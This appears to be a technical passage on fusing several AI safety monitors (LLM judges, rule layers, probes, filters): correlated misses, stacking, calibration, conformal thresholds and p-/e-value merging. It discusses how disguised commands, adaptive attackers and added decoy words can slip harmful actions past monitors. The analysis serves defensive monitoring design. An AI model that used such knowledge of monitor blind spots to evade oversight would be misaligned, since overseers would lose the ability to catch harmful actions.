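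Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each study measured difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among people, so an item that people find easy but every language model gets wrong counts as evidence of a shared weakness in the models. Yang used the share of other monitors that missed the case, so cases in a blind spot common to all language models count as difficult. Difficulty explained 54% to 62% of the excess overlap when Yang scored it using only the other judges, and 32% to 48% when the score also included the rule layer. Yang concludes that the share explained by difficulty can't be determined from the data, and that the unexplained remainder isn't proof of a shared mechanism.

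Yang tested one possible mechanism, that disguised commands might fool several judges at once. Harmful actions with disguised commands fooled two judges together less often than other harmful actions did, but there were too few of these joint misses to rule the idea out completely.

The cases that the rule layer caught are better evidence. Depending on the choice of judges, three judges together missed between 19 and 32 of the harmful actions, counting a request for review as a miss. The rule layer stopped between 17 and 28 of those. A list of text patterns could therefore catch most of the actions that the judges missed, which suggests that the judges share a weakness of their own. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three datasets. On the dataset furthest from that tuning, the rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions.

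### What a correlated layer still adds

Correlated errors do not make a second monitor useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that if a stack blocks a case whenever either monitor flags it, adding the second monitor reduces misses by

p₁ × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

A second monitor reduces misses whenever it catches anything that the first one lets through. Adding the second of Yang's two judges cut the miss rate by about half, from 10.5% to 5.2%, though this is still far above the 1.1% that would be expected if their errors were independent.

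Blocking when either monitor raises an alarm reduces misses but adds false alarms, and correlation between the monitors makes both effects smaller. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.4, this rule cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6% and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.6%. Independent monitors would cut the miss rate to 1% and raise the false-alarm rate to 2%. Lowering the first monitor's threshold also reduces misses at the expense of more false alarms, and it needs no second monitor, so it is the fair baseline for comparison.

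The formula also assumes that the cases stay the same. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let the adversary adapt to four pairs of safeguards, no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Voting can help less than the either-alarm rule, or even do harm, because weaker voters can outvote a stronger one. Removing any one of six of the nine judges on Kohli's panel raised its accuracy, in one case by 1.3 percentage points. Voting did help the programs that Ron and colleagues tested. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting gave little protection against a mistake that many programs shared, which left some groups failing on 419 inputs.

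Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safety technique whose failures differ from those of existing techniques, even if it is less reliable by itself. Yang's results support this for monitors. Yang added one more monitor to each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the newly caught cases across all four sets. A request for review counted as a miss. Adding the fourth judge caught 22 more cases, while adding the rule layer caught 86 more. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions alone, still caught 9 more. Yang also added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. These rules didn't improve any set of three judges, because the judges had already caught every case that the new rules gained.

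## Fitting a joint probability model to several monitors

An operator who knows that two monitors share errors can still combine them well, given enough labelled cases to estimate how often each combination of scores occurs among harmful cases and among harmless ones. The operator can then flag the combinations with the highest ratio of the first frequency to the second. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, when these frequencies are known exactly, this rule catches the most harmful cases for a given rate of false alarms.

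### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The joint likelihood ratio of a set of scores is

L(s₁, …, sₙ) = f(s₁, …, sₙ | harmful) / f(s₁, …, sₙ | harmless)

where f is how probable that exact combination of scores is in each class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer harmful cases than the rule that flags every case with L above a cutoff.

Flagging a combination of scores adds false alarms in proportion to how often harmless cases produce it, and catches harm in proportion to how often harmful cases do. L is the ratio of the second frequency to the first, so flagging the combinations with the highest L first, until false alarms reach the allowed limit, catches the most harm. The scores don't need to be calibrated or share a scale, and the base rate doesn't affect the order.

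If the monitors are conditionally independent given the class, the joint probability of their scores in each class is the product of the individual probabilities, so L is the product of the monitors' individual likelihood ratios. If they aren't, that product differs from L and can rank cases in the wrong order, which changing the threshold can't fix.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges who vote 0 or 1 on cases that are equally likely to belong to either class. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote together, and judge 2 tends to vote against them. Judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1 in 0.48% of class-0 cases and 0.02% of class-1 cases, so the probability of class 1 given those votes is 3.8%. Multiplying the judges' separate likelihood ratios gives 96.8%, even though each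 judge's error rates are exactly right.

The example is contrived, since two of the three judges are wrong most of the time and this pattern of votes occurs in only about one case in 400. Over all eight patterns, the published probabilities imply that the independence rule errs on 16.2% of cases and the best rule on 13.8%. As in Heckerman's tests, very inaccurate probabilities can lead to few extra wrong decisions.

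### Two monitors with correlated scores

Suppose an operator runs a guard model and a keyword filter. Within each class of cases (harmless or harmful), each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two monitors' scores have a correlation of ρ. Both monitors average 0 on harmless cases. On harmful cases, the guard averages 2 and the filter averages 1, so their separations are 2 and 1.

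The logarithm of L is then a weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant, with these weights:

guard: (2 − ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

filter: (1 − 2ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

If the scores are independent, the weights are 2 and 1. At a correlation of 0.5 they are 2 and 0, so the best rule uses only the guard's score. An operator who assumes independence and keeps the weights of 2 and 1 does worse than one who uses the guard alone. The weighted sum has an average of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 on harmful cases and a variance of 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 7, which gives a separation of 5/√7, or 1.89, compared with 2 for the guard alone.

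| Correlation | Best weights for guard and filter | Separation with best weights | Separation with weights 2 and 1 | Separation with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 and −1.67 | 2.24 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard alone catches 37% of harmful cases. At a correlation of 0.5, combining the monitors with weights of 2 and 1 catches 33%, while an operator who believed the monitors were independent would expect 46%.

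The filter loses its weight at a correlation of 0.5 because its score then adds no information about harm once the operator knows the guard's score. Among cases with the same guard score g, the filter's average score is ρg for harmless cases and ρg + 1 − 2ρ for harmful ones, and these averages are equal when the correlation ρ is 0.5.

At 0.8 the harmful cases have the lower average. If the guard gives a score of 2, the filter averages 1.6 on harmless cases and 1.0 on harmful ones. Suppose both monitors react to alarming words, and the filter reacts to little else. A high filter score then suggests that the words explain the guard's high score, just as the earthquake explained Mr. Holmes's alarm. The filter's negative weight subtracts the part of the guard's score that comes from those words, and the pair performs as well as two independent monitors.

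This is hard to use in a safety system. An attacker who worked out the weights could add alarming but irrelevant words to raise the filter's score and so lower the total. The weight is also only as accurate as the estimate of the correlation. *CRC-Screen*, the system for screening DNA orders, avoids the problem by fitting the weights freely and dropping any signal whose weight is negative. In the example above, dropping the filter lowers the share of harmful cases caught from 46% to 37%.

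A weighted sum is the best rule here only because the correlation is the same in both classes. If it differs, the log of L also contains squares and products of the scores. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every judge flags half of the harmful cases and half of the harmless ones, so a single vote gives no information about the class. But the judges mostly agree on harmful cases and split on harmless ones. With many judges, the amount of agreement identifies the class almost perfectly, while the product of the separate ratios is always 1.

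### Stacking

Operators rarely know the bell curves, but they can fit the weights directly. David Wolpert described the general method in 1992 under the name of stacked generalisation, and most people now call it stacking. The usual version for monitors is a logistic regression:

1. Run every monitor on labelled cases that none of them trained on.
2. Find the weights and constant in b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ that best predict the log-odds of harm, where each z is a monitor's logit.
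3. Apply the formula to new cases, and correct the result for the base rate.

Logistic regression on the monitors' scores is Platt scaling with several inputs. It doesn't assume independence, so with enough data from the guard and filter at a correlation of 0.5, it would arrive at weights of about 2 and 0 without anyone measuring the correlation. It does assume that a weighted sum of the scores is adequate.

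*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares ways of merging computer-security alerts, a task close to safety monitoring. One of the hand-set methods is the "noisy-OR", 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is also MYCIN's formula for positive evidence. At default settings, it had a recall of 0.62 and 290 false alarms a day. Counting corroboration by independent detector instead of by rule reduced false alarms to 78 a day and recall to 0.58. Giving more weight to rules that rarely fire resulted in 30 false alarms a day and a recall of 0.62. Because almost all the traffic is harmless, a rule's firing rate is close to its false-alarm rate, so weighting by rarity is a rough way of using likelihood ratios.

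The learned methods trained on three simulation runs and faced seven others:

| Method | Recall | Average precision | Recall within the top ten alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity-weighted noisy-OR | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Product of learned likelihood ratios | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Stacking found the most attacks and put more of them at the top of the list, though its average precision was the lowest. It also generalised to new types of attack better than the rules it combined. The product of ratios, which assumes independence, did worse than the best hand-set rule on all three measures. Three training runs is very little data, so the independence assumption may not be the only cause.

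The clearest recent result on combining safety monitors without fitted weights comes from Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, which combined seven monitors in pairs and held every pair to the same 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging the two scores beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, and all seven together did worse than the best one. Karne calls this stacking, but uses the word only to mean running several monitors at once. The last column of the Gaussian table shows the same effect, because equal weights give a weak, correlated monitor too much influence. Fitting the weights could have reduced those of the weak monitors to about zero, which would have avoided most of the loss but might not have produced any gain.

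Fitting weights barely helped the panel of nine judges that Kohli tested. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights based on the inverse of the correlation matrix, as in the Gaussian example. When the task was to choose the better chatbot answer, these weights closed 21% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. When it was to choose the likelier explanation for a story, they did worse than a plain majority vote. Nine judges have 36 pairwise correlations, and small errors in estimating them can change the weights a lot.

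Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of a panel worth about 2.2, but the experiments support only the narrower claim that the standard methods didn't do so on these tasks. The effective-votes formula describes an equally weighted panel. For the guard and filter at a correlation of 0.8, it gives 1.1 votes, yet the best weights achieve the same separation as two independent monitors.

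### Likelihood-ratio fusion

Biometric systems that check a person's face and fingerprints often estimate L directly. The designer collects pairs of scores from same-person and different-person comparisons, fits a joint distribution to each set, and divides one distribution by the other. A flexible distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves, can represent monitors whose errors overlap more in one class than in the other. Ordinary logistic regression on the scores can't do this without extra terms.

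Forensic speaker comparison also uses a likelihood ratio to report how strongly a recording supports the claim that a suspect is the speaker. The examiner reports the ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. This separates the change in belief from the final belief, two things MYCIN's experts tended to confuse. Examiners who use several comparison systems often combine the systems' scores with logistic regression and convert the output to a likelihood ratio.

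The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. If an operator sorts each of three monitors' scores into ten bins, there are 1,000 combinations in each class, and most of them will contain no harmful examples. Smooth curves reduce the problem but require assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Estimating each monitor's ratio separately and multiplying the results, as the security study did with its product of learned ratios, also needs less data, but it brings back the independence assumption.

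### Fitting a model without labels

Labels of harm are expensive, so some researchers estimate the monitors' error rates from their votes alone. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, and treats the true label as a hidden variable:

1. Guess each case's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each monitor's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
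3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each label, assuming conditional independence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

A model can estimate monitors' accuracy from how often they agree, without any labeled cases. Suppose three independent monitors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on harmful and harmless cases alike. Define a monitor's skill as twice its accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two monitors, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their skills. The three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, so the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The best monitor's skill is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

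If the two weaker monitors are replaced with identical copies of the one that is right 70% of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the best monitor 66% of the time. The same calculation then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the best monitor's at 66%, because without labels, agreement due to shared errors is indistinguishable from agreement due to correct answers.

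Language-model judges are a bad fit for this method because they share training data, model families and post-training, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Its best result was on the story task, where it scored 89.5% and majority vote scored 88.7%. The best single judge reached 91.2% on that task, but picking out that judge requires labels. According to *AGORA* (2026), sorting cases into a few classes also leaves an error that more data can't remove if the hidden quality is continuous, as the severity of harm arguably is.

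Newer methods also try to estimate the dependence. Kohli cites one from 2025, CARE, that models correlations between judges and reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which include a number for each pair of judges that raises or lowers the chance of both voting "yes", compared with independent judges. If these numbers are the same in both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlation. If they differ, the rule also needs a term for each pair of judges.

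They tested the models with six judges, fitting them to votes without labels:

| Method | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model, dependence differs by class | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Ising model, same dependence in both classes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Plain majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

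Modelling the dependence improved on the weighted vote by 7 percentage points on toxicity, which is the best evidence here that the extra parameters are worth fitting. However, the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat every combined vote on three of Kohli's four datasets.

The toxicity test was also easier than deployment in that half of the comments were toxic. These methods find the hidden split between cases that best explains the monitors' votes. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and one in 20 is a harmless security question that triggers several monitors, the methods will probably separate security questions from everything else. The operator needs some labelled cases to check which split they found.

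### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Many operators will prefer to calibrate each monitor separately and then average the probabilities. Statisticians call a weighted average of forecasts a linear opinion pool. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that the average of calibrated forecasts that differ from each other is not calibrated. It is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

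Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and two conditionally independent monitors each give a calibrated score of either 0.2 or 0.8.

| Scores | Average | Actual share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 94% |

The theorem doesn't depend on independence, and for two forecasts the proof takes only a few lines. If a forecast p is calibrated, its variance equals its covariance with the outcome. Take an average with weights w and 1 − w. Its covariance with the outcome is the weighted average of the two forecasts' covariances, which is also the weighted average of their variances. But the variance of the average is smaller than that by

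w(1 − w) × variance of (p₁ − p₂)

This is zero only if the two forecasts never differ. Otherwise the average varies too little for how closely it tracks the outcome.

The usual fix is to recalibrate after averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two fitted parameters and can push probabilities toward 0 or 1. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes how a version of this method corrected the same fault in forecasts of stock returns and daily temperatures. Platt scaling can also correct the average. In the table above, a slope of 2 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06. If the monitors were identical, the right slope would be 1, so the fitted slope shows roughly how much evidence the extra monitor adds.

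Raw guard scores are usually overconfident, while averaging tends to make scores underconfident. Averaging raw scores can therefore improve calibration, because the two errors partly cancel. Calibrating each monitor individually before averaging removes only the overconfidence and may make the average less accurate. The last calibration step should come after merging, though it can't make up for wrong weights.

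### How many harmful cases a joint model needs

Suppose an operator wants to confirm that two monitors together miss 0.1% of harmful cases. At that rate, 1,000 harmful cases will contain one joint miss on average.

| Harmful cases tested | Expected joint misses | What the operator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 560, as in Yang's study | 0.6 | Little, since there is a 57% chance of seeing none |
| 3,000 | 3 | If there are none, the rate is probably below 0.1% |
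| 10,000 | 10 | With 10 misses, the rate is between about 0.05% and 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | With 100 misses, the rate is between about 0.08% and 0.12% |

A rough estimate therefore takes about 10,000 harmful cases. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, finding that many means searching about 100 million exchanges. Developers use red-team attacks and synthetic examples instead, so they measure the joint miss rate for those cases.

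A logistic regression on three monitors estimates only four numbers, so a few hundred harmful cases may be enough to fit it. But it learns mostly from cases with middling scores, so it has to extrapolate to the cases that every monitor misses, which have low scores on all three. The weights can also be unreliable when data are scarce. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) finds that stacking can struggle on small datasets even with regularisation, which penalises extreme weights. An operator with few labels also has to decide whether to use them to calibrate every judge or to choose a smaller panel, a question that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examines.

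Harmless cases are much easier to collect than harmful ones because they make up almost all ordinary traffic. This makes joint false alarms much easier to measure than joint misses, although someone has to remove the few alarms that turn out to be real. When harm is rare, the rate of joint false alarms largely determines how much evidence a second alarm adds.

### Missing scores and refitting

Cascades leave a gap in the data because the more compute-intensive monitor runs on only some cases. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, runs on only the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates. Correlations between the monitors' scores on those exchanges make the monitors look far more independent than they are. If two monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across all harmless traffic, the correlation is about 0.21 within the 5.5% that the first monitor scores highest.

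A regression fitted to the escalated cases is still valid for them, because the first monitor's score alone determines which cases are escalated, and the regression already includes that score. The operator therefore needs two formulas, one for cases with both scores and one for cases with only the first. To learn what the second monitor would have caught among the cases that weren't escalated, the operator has to run it on a random sample of them.

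Biometric systems also have missing scores, for example when a fingerprint reader fails. Nandakumar, Jain and Ross note that most fusion schemes cannot account for missing scores, and show how to extend likelihood-ratio fusion to handle them. With a joint model, the system can use the likelihood ratio of whichever scores it has, without making up values for the others. This is safe in a cascade, where we know why a score is missing. But if a judge times out mainly on very long prompts, and attackers favour long prompts, then a missing score is itself evidence of an attack, and the model should include it.

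The fitted weights also depend on every monitor in the system. In the earlier example, the guard and filter had a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 3.33 and −1.67. Suppose an engineer retrains the filter and its separation is still 1, but it now relies on different words, so its correlation with the guard falls to 0.5. Each monitor's individual test results are unchanged, but with the old weights, the separation of the combined score drops from 2.24 to 1.73, which is worse than the guard alone. With the same weights and the old threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.6%.

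Changing one monitor without refitting the combination is the same mistake as changing one MYCIN rule and leaving the other numbers alone. To avoid it, the operator has to keep a labelled set of cases, rerun the changed monitor on all of them, and refit the weights and the threshold. If one of the monitors is a probe, updating the assistant also changes the activations that the probe reads, so the operator has to retrain the probe and refit the whole combination even if the other monitors haven't changed.

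## Setting thresholds with guarantees when dependence is unknown

An operator who can't fit a joint model may not need one. The best defence of current practice has four premises:

1. A stack only has to decide whether to block each case.
2. The operator can run the whole stack on labelled cases, count its errors and choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. The count already reflects any overlap between the monitors' errors.
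3. The labelled cases resemble those in deployment.
4. The error rate is all the operator needs to know.

If all four premises hold, the merged score only has to rank cases, and the merging rule doesn't have to be coherent. An average, a maximum or even MYCIN's formula would work. Anthropic and Reflection AI already choose thresholds by counting flags. The second premise is the most secure, because a version of it has been proved.

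### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the expected error on the next case below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that it works for any model and any distribution of cases. Suppose an operator has 19 labelled harmful cases and wants a stack to miss at most 10% of harmful cases.

1. Fix the monitors and the merging rule, then run the stack on the 19 cases.
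2. Sort the merged scores. Say the four lowest are 0.08, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.35.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses k and calculate (k + 1)/(19 + 1). The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as a miss.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most 0.10. Here k can be at most 1, so the threshold is 0.22, and the stack flags every case that scores 0.22 or more.

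The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability: the next harmful case and the 19 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The stack misses the new case only if its score is the lowest or second lowest of the twenty, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. (Ties can only reduce this.)

The proof does not depend on how the stack produced its scores, so the monitors could be independent, copies of each other, or even useless. A stack that gave random scores would meet the target by flagging about 90% of all traffic. The method limits misses, and the number of false alarms then depends on how well the merged score ranks cases. A merging rule that wrongly assumes independence can rank cases worse than the best single monitor does, as with the guard model and the keyword filter. The second premise therefore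 holds, but incoherent merging can still cause many extra false alarms.

A strict target also requires many harmful cases. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999. With fewer, the result is above 0.1% even if the stack misses none of them, so the only threshold allowed is one that flags everything.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is also an average over both the draw of calibration cases and the new case. With 19 calibration cases, there is a 42% chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 10%, and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold's miss rate is at most 10% needs at least 29 harmful cases, and with exactly 29 has to set the threshold at their lowest score.

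The method also assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the error. This is true of misses when the operator moves a single threshold, but not of a weighted total of misses and false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the expected error can come close to its maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each case the largest error it would have at the chosen setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to errors that can increase as the setting becomes more cautious.

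*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid procedure of this kind, but it still assumes exchangeability and a fixed model. An operator who fits the merging weights on some cases therefore has to set the threshold on different ones.

### A test on language models

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied the method to answers that a model is still writing. At each step, a second model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time that probability falls below a threshold. They set the threshold either with conformal risk control or with a stricter method that gives a stated level of confidence.

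They compared these simple thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test. At each step, e-valuator uses a separately trained classifier to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe answer than for a safe one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio passes a cutoff.

The tests covered three datasets:

- MATH, a set of competition problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitor had to catch wrong solutions.
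- Conversations between Anthropic's red-teamers and a model, with Llama Guard as the source of scores.
- FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with scores from a small model trained on that dataset.

The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their targets on all three. One version of e-valuator exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because its guarantee requires the true likelihood ratio and it had only an estimate. On the maths problems, the sequential tests tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through.

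The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. Monitors caught nearly all the harmful exchanges in FineHarm, but fewer than 80% of the harmful red-team conversations. Replacing the second model's scores on Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own token probabilities reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

Schirmer and colleagues state two main limits. A monitor can only be as good as its signal, including against adversaries, and a single threshold doesn't account for any change in scores as an answer gets longer. They leave combining several signals to future work, so the study supports this way of setting thresholds but doesn't test it on a stack of monitors. Their comparison of signals used false-alarm targets from 5% to 50%, whereas Anthropic aimed for 0.1%.

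### Merging p-values

Some operators can't measure the whole stack's errors. Each vendor may have tested its own monitor on private data, so nobody has run all the monitors on the same cases. Statisticians have found rules for merging scores that limit false alarms no matter how the errors overlap.

These rules start from p-values. A monitor's p-value for a case is the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. An operator who flags every case with a p-value of 1% or less will flag at most 1% of harmless cases. A p-value of 1% doesn't mean the case has a 1% chance of being harmless, because that chance also depends on the base rate.

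Suppose three monitors score the same exchange, and their p-values are 0.62%, 2.28% and 6.68%. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of monitors, which gives 1.9%. The method is valid because the chance that at least one of three events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

An average of p-values isn't itself a p-value, as Vovk and Wang (2012) explain in *Combining p-values via averaging*. Suppose that whenever one monitor's p-value is some number x below 2%, a second monitor's is 2% − x. Each monitor is valid on its own, but their average is exactly 1% for 2% of harmless cases, whereas a valid p-value would be 1% or lower for at most 1% of them. Doubling the average always fixes this, and no smaller factor works in general. In the earlier example, twice the average is 6.4%.

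Voting rules have a similar limit. If n monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases, a rule that requires k flags can have a false-alarm rate of up to n/k times 1%. For three monitors, that is 3% when one flag is enough, 1.5% when two are needed and 1% when all three are. A majority vote can therefore raise more false alarms than a single monitor, although it would flag only 0.03% of harmless cases if the monitors' errors were independent.

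Fisher's method (1932) multiplies the p-values and calculates how often independent monitors would produce a product that small. In the example it gives 0.075%, far below the other results. This can be badly wrong if the monitors aren't independent. Three copies of one monitor, each with a p-value of 2%, should give 2% together, but Fisher's method gives 0.065%, overstating the evidence about thirtyfold. Certainty factors overcounted the three Chernobyl reports in the same way.

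### Merging e-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 over harmless cases. A likelihood ratio is an e-value because f(s | harmful)/f(s | harmless) averages 1 over harmless cases. An operator who flags every case with an e-value of 100 or more will flag at most 1% of harmless cases, since a larger share would push the average above 1.

The average of several e-values is an e-value under any dependence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) proves that no useful rule beats the plain average among rules that treat all inputs alike and are valid under any dependence. If the e-values are independent, their product is also an e-value.

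Vovk and Wang explain the difference using bets against the claim that a case is harmless. Averaging splits one dollar between several bets, while multiplying stakes the whole dollar on the first bet and all the winnings on the second. Multiplying is fair only if the second bet's odds are still fair once the first result is known. E-values with that property are called sequential, and their product is valid even without independence. In a stack, the second monitor's likelihood ratio would have to compare harmful and harmless cases that received the same score from the first. A copy of the first monitor would then have a ratio of 1. But the operator lacks the joint data needed to calculate these ratios.

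*Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that e-values are easy to merge when they are dependent and hard to merge when they are independent, while the reverse is true of p-values.

E-values also put votes and averages into one framework. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) treats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate as an e-value of 100 if it raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging three such tests gives 33 for one alarm, 67 for two and 100 for three. The reciprocals of these averages are the false-alarm limits for votes, which are 3%, 1.5% and 1%.

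This helps the case for averaging logits. Averaging the logarithms of likelihood ratios gives the logarithm of their geometric mean. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so it is also a valid e-value under any dependence. MYCIN's formula multiplies likelihood ratios, so it needs independence or sequential evidence. A weighted average like Anthropic's would give the same guarantee as the geometric mean if each logit were the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but nobody has shown that they are.

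### How much the safe rules lose

Suppose the three monitors' scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless cases and on 2 for harmful ones. The p-values in the example then come from scores of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and the likelihood ratios are 20, 7.4 and 2.7. Their product is 403, which limits false alarms to 0.25%, while their average is 10, which limits false alarms only to 10%. An operator with a 1% target would flag the case under Fisher's method or the product, but not under any of the rules that are safe under any dependence.

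The next table shows how each rule performs over many cases when the operator aims for at most 1% false alarms.

| Rule | False alarms, independent monitors | Harmful cases caught | False alarms, identical monitors | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, with a threshold measured on the whole stack | 1% | 87% | 1% | 37% |
| Fisher's method | 1% | 84% | 6.1% | 67% |
| Multiply e-values, flag at 100 | 0.1% | 66% | 3.9% | 59% |
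| Bonferroni | 1% | 56% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Twice the average p-value | below 0.001% | 5% | 0.5% | 28% |
| Average e-values, flag at 100 | 0.02% | 11% | 0.05% | 10% |

One monitor would catch 37% of harmful cases. With independent monitors, Bonferroni improves on that, but both kinds of averaging do much worse. With identical monitors, all three safe rules do worse than one monitor. Fisher's method and the product catch more harmful cases when the monitors are identical, but only because they exceed the 1% limit.

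Simulations by Vovk and Wang show the same pattern for p-values. Bonferroni did best when the tests were nearly independent, averaging did well when they overlapped heavily, and a scaled geometric mean was a good compromise in most settings. _Testing with p*-values_ (2020) also describes using twice the average p-value as quite conservative, and often weaker than Bonferroni unless the p-values are very highly correlated.

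The top row is the strongest argument for current practice, because measuring the threshold on the whole stack meets the target in both situations and catches far more harm than the safe rules do. It requires only harmless cases that every monitor has scored, which are easy to collect. The safe rules are mainly useful when those cases don't exist.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

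The third premise is much weaker. The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues tested came close to its 5% false-alarm target on the test sessions as a whole, but its false-alarm rate and the share of harmful sessions it caught both varied widely between sources.

| Source of sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding work | 0.6% | none included |
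| Synthetic red-teaming | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.3% | 89.8% |

Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed throughout. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate on deployment data was about twelve times the rate on SWE-chat. The 5% target applied to one mixture of sources, so an operator with a different mixture would get a different rate.

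If an operator knows how much more common each kind of case is in deployment than in the calibration data, conformal risk control can weight the calibration cases to match. If the change is unknown, the error can rise by as much as the difference between the calibration and deployment populations. For example, if a stack misses 1% of harmful cases and a tenth of the harmful traffic then switches to a new attack that it always misses, the miss rate rises to about 11%.

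Attackers cause this kind of change because they look for inputs that the stack misses and then reuse them. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover adversaries only if they are limited to a declared set of changes. If that set is a list of rewordings, the operator would calibrate on whichever version of each harmful case gets the lowest score. The guarantee doesn't cover a rewording that isn't on the list.

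Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had found against the model. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

The monitored model can change too. Pre-deployment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute indicate that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let monitors catch them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so a miss rate measured on an older model may underestimate the miss rate on its successor.

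Even when nothing changes, the average miss rate can also meet its target while the rate for one category is far above it. Suppose a stack misses 2% of 900 harmful cyber requests and 30% of 100 harmful biology requests. That is 48 misses in 1,000 cases, which meets a 5% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by calculating a threshold for each category and using the strictest one for all traffic. The stack can then work without identifying a new case's category, but it raises more false alarms. Each category also needs at least 19 harmful cases for a 5% target, and someone has to think of the category in advance.

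### Decisions that need a probability

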